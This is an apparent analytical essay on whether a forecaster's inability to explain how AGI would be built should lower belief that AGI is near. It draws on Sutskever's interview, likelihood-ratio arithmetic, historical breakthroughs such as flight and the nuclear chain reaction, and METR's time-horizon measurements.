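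A commenter who agreed with Davies went further, asking why Sutskever had said five to twenty years rather than five to twenty months or fifty to two hundred years. The commenter wanted forecasters to describe the path from today's AI to AGI step by step, and wrote that people should entirely disregard forecasts from those who have no detailed answer and are going by gut feeling.

### What the transcript supports

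Davies is right that Sutskever never describes the method. The remark about value functions doesn't describe it, because a few minutes earlier Sutskever said that anything one can do with a value function one can also do without it, only more slowly. About an hour into the interview, he says they are discussing "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build".

However, the title of Davies's post goes too far. Sutskever refused to give an answer, which doesn't show that he has none. Davies also leaves out Sutskever's next point, that humans prove it can be done because they learn this way. Sutskever had already argued that evolution may explain why people are good at seeing and moving, since their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. It can't have prepared anyone specifically for mathematics or programming, which are too recent, yet people learn those well. He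 infers that humans have a better general way of learning, which researchers could find and copy. He admits one possible obstacle, that neurons may do more computing than people think.

The existence of human brains is a decent reason to believe that AGI is possible. But it doesn't help us judge whether AGI is twenty years away or two hundred, because the same evidence was available in 1956.

Sutskever also claims less than Davies implies. He says his company, Safe Superintelligence, has some ideas that seem promising and is investigating whether they are. So by his own description, he is keeping quiet about untested ideas, not a finished design. Nobody asked him to justify his dates. When he said "5 to 20", Patel checked that he meant years and moved on to what would happen to the other AI companies.

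Very little has come out since. In August 2026, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, noted that the company had published no research in two years. An investor whose firm has backed the company had just hinted that he was trying an unnamed new model, which he called the most important release of the year. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also reported that the company might soon show a product. A working model would be much better evidence than an explanation. Sutskever made a similar point to Patel when he said that reading an essay about what AI will do doesn't compare with seeing an AI do it.

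### The argument in three lines

The reasoning behind the how-to-build question goes roughly like this:

1. If AGI were near, the forecaster could say how to build it.
2. The forecaster cannot say how to build it.
3. Therefore AGI is not near.

The commenter comes closer to this conclusion than Davies does, writing that nobody should think AGI is imminent until there are promising ideas for solving all the open research problems.

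The claim that people should disregard a forecast is weaker than the claim that AGI is far off. If the reader who earlier moved from 10% to 25% on a forecaster's word learns that the forecaster was only guessing, that reader goes back to 10%. To go below 10%, the reader would need evidence that AGI is not coming by 2031, which the forecaster's bad guess does not provide.

The argument for "not near" is valid, so its conclusion is true if both premises are. Because Sutskever refused to answer, we can't be sure that he is unable to. The bigger problem is the premise that a forecaster could answer if AGI were near. A forecaster might be unable to for at least four reasons.

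### Why there might be no account to give

A forecaster may decline to explain how the system would be built in order to keep the method secret. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary published the same day as the interview, calls Sutskever's secrecy "a bit lame" and points out that people can describe ideas in general terms without making them easy to copy. It guesses that Safe Superintelligence has no fantastic ideas that its rivals lack, and that secrecy conveniently hides this.

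That may be right, but outsiders can't tell, because a company with a great idea and a company with none can both stay silent. Silence is also fairly common. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 AI research laboratories founded over two years, only slightly more than half of which had published any code. A refusal to explain is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to explain, but it shouldn't make the forecaster more credible either.

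The knowledge may also be spread over many people. A reply to the forum post *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* lists some of what AGI would need besides the right algorithms, including cheap and powerful chips, fast connections between them, software for managing huge computing jobs, good debugging tools, and someone willing to fund the work. Few people understand all of these in detail, and a forecaster who works outside the AI companies may not know the newest methods at all. A forecaster can therefore reasonably leave gaps in the details, but should still know the main lines of research.

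To build a modern AI system, engineers choose a type of neural network, a large collection of examples and a measure of success. A computer then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the results improve, so engineers don't design the system part by part as they would a bridge. *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* notes that researchers make many of their choices by experiment and rules of thumb, and that the mathematical theory of why these systems work lags far behind what they can do. Builders can therefore specify how to train a system without being able to explain the abilities it gains. Davies asks the industry to say what intelligence, learning and thinking are, but the people who built today's chatbots could not have done so beforehand.

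The same post gives this lack of theory as a reason to distrust the experts. If researchers don't know why their systems work, their forecasts may rest on watching AI improve quickly, which a layperson can do too. One person replied that, by this reasoning, we should trust experts more when they have a theory of their systems. Yet fifty years earlier it would have been a mistake to trust the timelines of the experts on rule-based AI. That one case shows that having a theory doesn't guarantee good forecasts, though theory may still help. Another reply, which seems harder to answer, is that anyone who thinks nobody understands deep learning should also be less sure of their own view that it will never get to AGI.

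Finally, a forecaster who could give a complete answer would have almost invented AGI already. If they could list every step from today's systems to AGI, and knew that each step would work, building it would mostly take money and labour. Anyone who rejects all forecasts without such a list will accept one only when AGI is about to arrive, which is too late for a ministry that needs five years to prepare.

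Even the inventors of the right design may not recognise it. Sutskever points out that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, came out of experiments that used no more than 64 processors from 2017. Patel adds that it became the standard only after researchers tried it with increasing computing power. In 2017 its inventors could describe the transformer exactly, but they could not have been sure how capable systems built on it would become.

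### "I don't see how" at two years and at fifty

Prominent scientists were saying in 2017 that AGI was decades away, and one of their main reasons was that they had no idea how to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that year that not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before it. He cited remarks that Wilbur Wright, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Rutherford made a few years before powered flight and nuclear energy.

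Yudkowsky gives several reasons why the feeling changes so late. To know that AGI is decades away, an expert would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard each will be to find, and experts tend to learn this only when most of the pieces have been found. Most experts also judge by what they know themselves, but the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in the field know. And people judge a problem's difficulty by how hard it would be with the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.

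Yudkowsky concluded that "I don't see how to build it" is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Some scientists had implied that they would believe AGI was close once they personally saw how to build it with current tools. He thought people who wait for this sign will wait until it is too late to prepare.

Yudkowsky aimed the argument at confident sceptics, but it also applies to confident believers. A forecaster who doesn't know how anyone will build AGI can't conclude from that ignorance that the wait will be short. Yudkowsky accepts this, saying that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right and that it is rarely possible to predict the timing of such developments with confidence more than a year or two ahead. On this view, Sutskever's "five to twenty years" and a sceptic's "fifty" both need some support other than the forecaster's sense of the problem.

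One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it comes up 1. This takes 20 rolls on average, and just before the successful roll the player still expects to need 20 more. The player hasn't made a mistake, because nothing about the earlier rolls shows that the 1 is coming.

Research usually gives more warning than a die does, because prototypes start to work and more people in the field come to believe in a method. Another reader, who worked on applications of machine learning and thought AI was further off than Yudkowsky did, objected that Yudkowsky wasn't being probabilistic enough. Some company might technically have AGI in a secret laboratory, the reader argued, but that didn't make it likely. The objection is fair, and a likelihood ratio addresses it by treating a missing account of how the system would be built as evidence, but not as conclusive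 evidence.

### How far a missing account should move a reader

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader asks for a convincing account of how people will build it, and nobody can provide one.

Suppose such an account would be missing 98% of the time if AGI were not near and, for the reasons above, 80% of the time if it were. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 98, or about 0.82. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 by 0.82 lowers the reader's probability that AGI is near only slightly, from 20% to 17%.

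Now suppose people near success can normally explain what they are doing, so that the account would be missing only 20% of the time if AGI were near. The ratio is 20 divided by 98, or about 0.2, and the reader's probability that AGI is near drops from 20% to 5%. The table also shows how that probability would change if somebody did produce a convincing account.

| How often an account comes with near success | Missing if AGI is near | Missing if it is not | 20% becomes, if the account is missing | 20% becomes, if somebody gives one |
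|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom | 80% | 98% | 17% | 71% |
| Usually | 20% | 98% | 5% | 91% |

These percentages are made up, but they show that a forecaster's account of how to build the system can be strong evidence even if the lack of one means little. The how-to-build question therefore works better as a chance for forecasters to gain a lot of credibility than as a test they must all pass.

The forecaster's account deserves this much credit only if it is hard to fake. The table assumes that a convincing account would turn up only 2% of the time if AGI were not near. Plans are much easier to produce. The AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have each published a research programme for reaching human-level AI, and people will write such programmes whether AGI is five years away or fifty. If a plausible plan would exist 90% of the time when AGI was near and 80% of the time when it wasn't,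 finding one would raise a 20% probability of near-term AGI only to 22%.

The drop to 17% or to 5% depends largely on how much time is left. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, which leaves about a year, so somebody at an AI company should already know roughly how to build it. If the people leading that work admitted in private that they had no idea, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. A system that arrives in 2045 could depend on an idea that nobody has until 2040, so the lack of an account in 2026 would be almost no evidence against a forecast for 2045.

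A chief scientist who is free to talk should be able to say more than an outside forecaster or someone bound by secrecy. Several years ahead, it is reasonable to expect a general description of the route, but not a blueprint. The invented forecaster doesn't work at an AI company, and the forecast date is about five years away, so the lack of a blueprint should reduce confidence in the forecast only a little, and 17% is probably closer to the right probability than 5%. Confidence should fall further if a forecaster can't even name a likely route.

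If ten forecasters all fail to explain how the system would be built, their answers are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because they probably all fail for the same reason, that nobody has published a solution. A reader therefore shouldn't apply the ratio ten times, which would lower 20% to about 3%.

### More of the same, or something new

Forecasters who expect AGI to come from the continued growth of present methods can most easily explain how it would be built. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in India that "on our current trajectory" early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. A forecaster with this view can say that companies will build AGI much as they build AI now, with more computing power and more training. Sutskever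 told Patel that in the older part of this recipe, companies put computing power and data into a neural network of a certain size, knowing that the results will improve if they scale everything up. He said that companies love this because it is a low-risk way to invest.

Davies's complaint doesn't apply to such a forecast, because the forecaster has said how people will build AGI. The account may still be wrong, since growth could slow, or continue without ever producing AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At the same summit, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, questioned whether current architectures can reach AGI. The dispute is then about whether growth will continue and what it can't supply, and people can investigate both without knowing any company's secrets.

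Breakthrough-based forecasts, such as Sutskever's, rely on ideas that nobody has had yet, or at least nobody has shown to work. He told Patel that making AI systems a hundred times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform them, and that the field was returning from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research". He expected present methods to go some distance and then "peter out". Days later he clarified that they would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports.

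A graph of past progress can't show when somebody will have a new idea. Forecasters who say AGI still requires breakthroughs but give a narrow range of dates should therefore also explain how many breakthroughs they think are needed and why they expect them within that range.

A simple model shows how much they are assuming. Suppose AGI needs one breakthrough, which has the same chance of happening each year. Call the chance that it doesn't happen in a given year q. The chance that it comes after year five but no later than year twenty is:

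q⁵ − q²⁰

The probability that the breakthrough comes between five and twenty years from now is never more than 47%, whatever the yearly chance of success. If the yearly chance is high, the breakthrough will probably come within five years, and if it is low, the wait will probably be longer than twenty. The probability is highest when the yearly chance is about 9%.

If AGI needs three such breakthroughs, one after another, the total wait becomes more predictable, because a quick one can make up for a slow one. The chance that the third arrives between five and twenty years from now is then at most about 75%. Real research doesn't have a constant yearly chance of success, since funding and the number of researchers change. But someone who is 90% sure of a range like Sutskever's must know, or believe they know, something about the missing ideas that makes their arrival more predictable than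 this.

Sutskever gave no probability for his range, so he may not be very confident in it. He might also have good private evidence, since he told Patel that his company had made "quite good progress" over the past year. A forecaster who gives a much wider range needs less of this kind of support. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, which allows for ideas that come late.

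Some of the earliest predicted dates depend on both growth and breakthroughs. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. A forecaster who believes this can admit that important ideas are missing and say that AI will help find them. They don't need to know what the ideas are, but they should be able to explain how AI will become good enough at research to find them. They should also explain why faster coding and more experiments would lead to new ideas, and not just quicker improvements to old ones.

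Patel never got an answer from Sutskever about how to build a human-like learner. A year later, Patel nevertheless expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz, who was writing about reactions to a new report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

### Fairer questions to ask

A doubter can learn a lot by asking for much less than a blueprint. A forecaster should be able to say which obstacles remain, how people are trying to overcome each one, and why the forecast range isn't ten times longer.

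Suppose the invented forecaster names two obstacles to AI matching top experts by the end of 2031: AI systems don't keep learning on the job, and they go off track on projects that last weeks. The forecaster thinks researchers have a 70% chance of overcoming each obstacle in time and treats the two outcomes as independent. The forecaster's even odds come from multiplying 0.7 by 0.7, which gives 49%.

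The doubter now has something specific to dispute. Someone who gives each of the two obstacles only a 30% chance of being overcome gets 9%. Someone who accepts the 70% but sees a third obstacle just as hard gets 34%. Long lists can make the forecast look too unlikely. Multiplying twelve obstacles at 90% each gives only 28%, which is too low if a single advance would remove most of them. The doubter should check whether the obstacles are independent before multiplying.

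A forecaster can say what people are trying on each obstacle without giving away secrets. Sutskever could have said how many of his company's ideas had passed a serious test without describing any of them. A date of 2031 is easier to believe if the invented forecaster can say that several methods already work in small experiments and that two companies are now trying them at full size. A forecaster who answers that somebody will think of something has given no reason to expect a solution by then.

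The commenter's question about why Sutskever didn't say fifty to two hundred years is better than the demand for a step-by-step path. A growth-based forecaster can answer it with a rate. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that AI must handle projects 64 times as long as it can today, and that the length it can handle doubles every eight months. Six doublings are needed, so the wait is four years. For the wait to be forty years, each doubling would have to take 80 months, and the forecaster can ask the doubter what would slow progress that much.

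A forecaster whose estimate depends on a breakthrough can't use such a rate, but might point to how long similar problems took to solve or how far current attempts have got. If the forecaster can only say that fifty years feels too long, the commenter is right that the number is a gut feeling, and the reader should stay close to the starting probability.

Sceptics should have to explain why they say fifty years and not five. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense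 to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within a few months a new method had reached about 70%. The Winograd prediction still stood when Yudkowsky wrote about it, with a year to go, but he expected the person who made it was more nervous.

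## What builders could explain before earlier breakthroughs

Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi each dismissed something that then happened. Yudkowsky cited all three, and they are the usual historical evidence that people on the verge of an invention often can't explain it. The original records of these cases are messier than the retellings.

For comparison with other cases, an "account" here means a description of the main steps that knowledgeable colleagues would have found workable at the time, and "soon" means within about ten years. The 2031 forecast covers only five years, so the cases with short gaps are the most useful.

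### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

According to Great Aviation Quotes, Wilbur Wright confessed when accepting a gold medal in Paris in November 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. In another version of the story he said a thousand years, so fifty years was probably not a considered estimate.

Wilbur Wright said this on the way home from a bad summer of gliding at Kitty Hawk, when he was ready to give up. The brothers' new glider produced much less lift than they expected from the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German gliding pioneer. They steadied the machine by twisting its wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle. That side should have risen, but sometimes it sank.

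In September 1901, about a month after saying that flight was fifty years away, Wilbur Wright told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that flying required wings, an engine, and a way to balance and steer. He thought others had largely dealt with the wings and the engine, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody worked out balance. The brothers already had most of a control system and suspected that a tail fin would fix its fault. So Wright could have given a decent answer if asked how to build an aeroplane. His remark about fifty years is good evidence that a leading builder's dates can be badly wrong, but not that builders can't explain what they are about to build.

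### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the atom for power was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that he was discussing one method, firing a beam of protons at atoms. He was right that this method is hopelessly inefficient. According to Invention and Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he stressed that he meant "with our present knowledge", and Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him.

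A 1939 biography's version of the speech weakens this defence. In it, Rutherford said that we cannot control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value and are "not likely ever to be able to do so". The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and talked the idea down because he feared a terrible weapon. If so, the remark isn't evidence of what he could explain. Jenkin's theory is hard to test because Rutherford would have tried to leave no trace of a belief he was hiding.

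Rutherford was also less wrong about timing than people suggest. The first nuclear chain reaction came nine years after his 1933 speech, but he was talking about a source of power, and Britain's first nuclear power station opened 23 years after the speech, in 1956.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspapers. He recalled in *England 1933*, a transcript of his memories, that it occurred to him while crossing a street that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. Popular histories date this to the morning after the speech, but Szilard could only say that it was around August, September or October.

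Szilard understood the principle of a nuclear chain reaction but didn't know which element would work or how to look for it. He guessed beryllium, which seemed unstable only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines the patent Szilard applied for in 1934.

On Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Alex Wellerstein describes the main example in Szilard's patent, in which carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth in a chain that could keep going but not grow. The example also needs neutrons that travel in bound pairs, which nobody had observed. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the patent, though working on it left Szilard unusually well prepared when fission was discovered. A reader of the blog objected that Rutherford had proposed such paired neutrons in 1920, so the idea was less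 eccentric than it looks.

Szilard had assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to withdraw it because, as he recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940*, he couldn't make the process work. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up chemical evidence that uranium splits when neutrons hit it. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter by telegram.

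The first reactor ran less than four years after that letter. This is a better example than any of the famous remarks because the person who had thought hardest about chain reactions had no workable account of one, and the letter shows that he gave up in the same month as the discovery.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Fermi expressed his doubts in early 1939, soon after Szilard learned that uranium splits. Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction, and asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi so. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When the two went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons and that someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

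Fermi's 10% estimate covered both whether fission released neutrons, which nobody had yet looked for, and whether those neutrons could sustain a chain reaction. A popular retelling, If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, leaves out the first uncertainty, so the estimate seems to be about chain reactions alone. Suppose Fermi thought the neutrons were 20% likely to exist, and a chain reaction 50% likely if they did. The split is invented, but it multiplies to his 10%. Once somebody found the neutrons, his estimate would have risen to 50% without him changing his mind about anything else.

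Szilard and Walter Zinn found the neutrons in a single afternoon, on 3 March, and Fermi's own experiment soon gave the same result. Uranium gave off about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Fermi's 10% estimate was out of date within weeks, so it is misleading to quote it as his view of a reactor that was nearly four years away.

Fermi had also thought independently that fission might release neutrons and allow a chain reaction, and he had already discussed this at a private meeting in Washington. He and Szilard agreed on how a chain reaction would work but disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. All of this comes from Szilard, who was recalling an argument he had taken part in about twenty years earlier.

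They still had to ensure that enough neutrons went on to split more uranium. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem* explains that some neutrons escape, and uranium or impurities absorb others without any splitting. The reaction continues only if these losses are smaller than the surplus that splitting produces. Fermi and Szilard first tried mixing uranium with water and thought they had shown it would work, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake. In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite looked much more promising.

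Colleagues could check that account, which came about three and a half years before Fermi's team started the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, in Chicago in December 1942. It was incomplete, because neither man realised that such a reactor would produce plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb, until another physicist wrote to Szilard about it in 1940.

### Plans that worked

The first atomic bomb was tested in July 1945. By the end of 1942, the physicists working on it could already explain that it needed enough plutonium or uranium of the right kind, and a way to bring the material together before it blew itself apart. Fermi had by then worked out on a blackboard how to calculate the critical size of a chain-reacting sphere, according to a recollection in Argonne National Laboratory's *The "Last Universal Scientist" Takes Charge*.

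Part of the plan failed during development. The designers had meant to fire one piece of plutonium into another down a gun barrel, but in 1944 they found that plutonium from their reactors would start reacting too early, so they switched to crushing a ball of it with explosives.

When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, engineers also had a good but unfinished account of how to do it. They understood rockets and orbits well, but the United States had put only one man in space, for fifteen minutes. NASA didn't decide until 1962 that a small craft would go down to the surface while the main one waited in orbit. Astronauts landed in July 1969.

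In both projects, builders knew the main scientific principles and governments funded work on several hard problems at once. A forecaster who describes a route to AGI may have neither advantage.

### Plans that ran late

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They had good reason for optimism, since their program, the Logic Theorist, had already proved theorems from a standard work on logic. They could also explain how the program worked. It searched through possible steps, using rules of thumb to skip unpromising ones.

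Chess was much harder to search. With about thirty legal moves in a typical position, looking four moves ahead for each side means about 656 billion sequences, and Simon and Newell's rules of thumb could not cut that number down enough. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after their prediction and thirty years later than they had expected. They were broadly right about the method, since Deep Blue won by searching up to 200 million positions a second.

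Marvin Minsky gave a broader account in 1961, when he divided the problem of AI into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and discussed how programs might do each. In a 1967 book he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This prediction is in his own words, unlike the magazine quotation he denied, and it was wrong by any ordinary reading of "generation".

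Physicists have had a plausible plan for fusion power for even longer. The plan is to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei join and release energy, while magnetic fields hold the hot gas in place. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. The hydrogen bomb had already proved that fusion releases enormous energy, but the gas kept leaking out of the magnetic fields in ways physicists had not foreseen.

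In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion experiment than its lasers delivered to the fuel, though the lasers drew about a hundred times that output from the grid. No power station runs on fusion yet. Supporters blame a lack of money as well as the physics, with some justification. An American plan of 1976 gave different dates for different budgets, and Congress never paid for the faster schedules. Missing those dates is therefore not the same kind of failure as missing a date that was forecast without conditions.

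Driverless cars are harder to classify because they have partly arrived. In 2016 Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. Engineers could describe in detail the sensors and maps that located the car, the neural networks that recognised what was around it, and the software that chose a path. Prototypes had been driving through mock city streets since 2007.

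Ford abandoned its plan, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, and it has expanded since. Its cars operate only in areas the company has chosen, and remote staff can help them when they get stuck. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, said in October 2025 that the job was nowhere near done. Two forecasters could have given the same account of the technology even if one predicted "driverless taxis in some cities by 2020", which was about right, and the other predicted that most people would no longer need to drive, which was badly wrong.

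### An ability that came with scale

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Its developers had trained it to predict the next piece of text. They found that it could often do a task without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples, even though nobody had written a procedure for learning from examples.

Accuracy at addition depended heavily on model size. Given examples, GPT-3 got essentially all two-digit additions right, while a smaller version with 13 billion parameters, trained in the same way, got only about half right. The jump may look more sudden than it was. A sum counts as wrong if any digit is wrong, so steady improvement on each digit can produce a steep rise in correct answers.

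OpenAI's researchers partly anticipated that a language model could pick up new tasks from a few examples. An earlier model had shown weaker signs of this ability, and they thought it plausible that it would grow with scale. If asked in 2019 how they would build such a program, they might have answered "train a much bigger text predictor". Many experts would not have accepted that as an explanation, although it was right. Whether a forecaster has given an account therefore depends partly on who is judging it.

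GPT-3's success at addition gives some support to AGI forecasts that rely on scaling up present methods, but it is only one success. Larger training runs have also left many weaknesses in place, and success at addition doesn't show that scale will supply whatever else AGI needs.

### Sorting the cases

Whether builders could explain a breakthrough in advance depends as much on the date as on the technology. Nobody could give a workable account of a nuclear chain reaction in December 1938, but Szilard could by July 1939.

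| | Arrived within about ten years | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Good account at the time** | Powered flight, from 1901 (partial account); chain reaction, from July 1939; atomic bomb, from 1942; Moon landing, from 1961 | Computer chess champion, from 1957; human-level AI, from the 1960s; fusion power, from 1955; driverless cars on most roads, from 2016 |
| **No good account** | Chain reaction, from December 1938; learning from examples in the prompt, from about 2018 (arguable) | Making gold by chemistry, from 1600; sending people out of the solar system, from 1932 |

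Some breakthroughs came soon even though their builders couldn't give a good explanation beforehand of how to achieve them, while some good explanations were not soon followed by a breakthrough. The breakthroughs without a good explanation refute the claim that if AGI were near, a forecaster could always say how to build it. But the likelihood ratio depends on how often that claim fails, which these cases don't establish.

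The famous cases can't show how often experts who said "not soon" were wrong, because people collected them for being surprising. Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away appears in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, along with a 1903 newspaper editorial that said flying machines would take one to ten million years. Such lists leave out the many people who said "not soon" and were right.

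The bottom right of the table is by far the largest group, but hardly anyone records its cases. One is a remark Szilard made to an acquaintance in 1932, a year before he thought of the neutron chain reaction, that only atomic energy could give people the means to leave the solar system. He gave no date, and people still haven't travelled beyond the Moon's vicinity. Writers retell the story of the London street but leave out this remark, though both appear in the same recollections.

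A hypothetical example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose a historian could list 1,000 things that inventors wanted to build, and that 20 of them were built within ten years.

| | All 1,000 goals | The ones people retell |
|---|---|---|
| Good account, arrived | 15 | 5 |
| No good account, arrived | 5 | 5 |
| Good account, did not arrive | 100 | 5 |
| No good account, did not arrive | 880 | 1 |

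In the full list, 13% of the goals with an account of how to build them were achieved, compared with only 0.6% of those without one. The retold cases alone would suggest that lacking an account is a good sign, because five of the six goals without one were achieved, compared with half of those with one.

With these numbers, a missing account would lower a 20% forecast to about 6%. If 15 of the 20 successes had lacked an account instead of five, the forecast would fall only to about 17%. A writer could pick the same famous stories in either case, so anyone who cites Wright and Fermi to show that a missing account hardly matters is assuming, rather than showing, that successes often lacked one.

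### What a fair sample would need

A historian measuring how often research goals were achieved would have to choose the goals before looking at their outcomes. The historian could start with old research proposals, government plans and surveys of what scientists hoped to build, but would need to include every goal in them, even those now forgotten. AGI is comparable to goals that serious research fields were pursuing, so the comparison should exclude alchemy and perpetual motion. Including them would add failures from which we could learn little about AI.

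For each goal, the historian would choose a date and gather what the builders were saying then, including surviving notes and letters, because published papers alone would miss secret work. From 1940, American physicists held back papers on chain reactions, so a reader of the journals would have underestimated how much they could explain. Judges would then rate each account without knowing the outcome. This is difficult with aeroplanes and atomic bombs, which everyone recognises, but easier with obscure industrial processes. Before anyone checked the results, the historian would also need to write a rule for classifying goals that have been only partly achieved, such as driverless cars.

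The sample would have to be large. If only 2% of goals arrive within ten years, 1,000 goals give 20 successes. If five of those lacked an account, the true share of successes without one could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%. The historian should also record how long before each arrival a workable account first appeared. For the chain reaction it was about three and a half years, so even the best-informed person in the field could not have given a workable account to a doubter who asked five years ahead.

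## Testing the reasons behind a forecast

Few forecasters could explain how to build AGI five years before it exists, but they can give reasons for their dates. Those who expect it soon usually cite a fast-rising trend, a published model, or AI's growing role in AI research. Sceptics usually reply that AI lacks some ability that AGI requires. How much any of these reasons should change a reader's mind depends on how often the same evidence would appear if AGI were not near.

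### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend forecasters cite most is in the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for the research organisation METR.

METR starts by timing professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, on a set of computer tasks. One of the shortest, picking the script out of four file names, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing share trades by a factor of thirty takes eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than they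 would an ordinary average.

AI systems then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

An AI with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

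### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, one working month, as a milestone. A new employee starts to be useful after about that long, so an AI with a 167-hour horizon might be able to learn its way around a project in a similar way.

The horizon must double about 3.4 times (log₂(167/16)) to grow from 16 hours to 167, a month of work. That would take 14 months if it doubles every four months, reaching 167 hours in mid-2027, or 24 months if it doubles every seven, reaching it in spring 2028. Readers who want AI to be more reliable can start from the 80% horizon, which was about 3.1 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.8 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower one. Even the latest of these dates is in 2029, two years before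 the invented forecast's deadline.

The seven-month figure comes from the whole record since 2019. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At 89 days, AI would reach a working month in about ten months. But the new tasks partly caused the speed-up. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and METR thinks the two sets probably differ slightly in difficulty.

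So far, progress has, if anything, been faster than the trend predicted. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and got a central date of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon. Extrapolating from the latest figure gives spring 2028, even at the slow rate. Something similar happened with a related measure, the time horizon of AI systems that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model did so well on the tasks.

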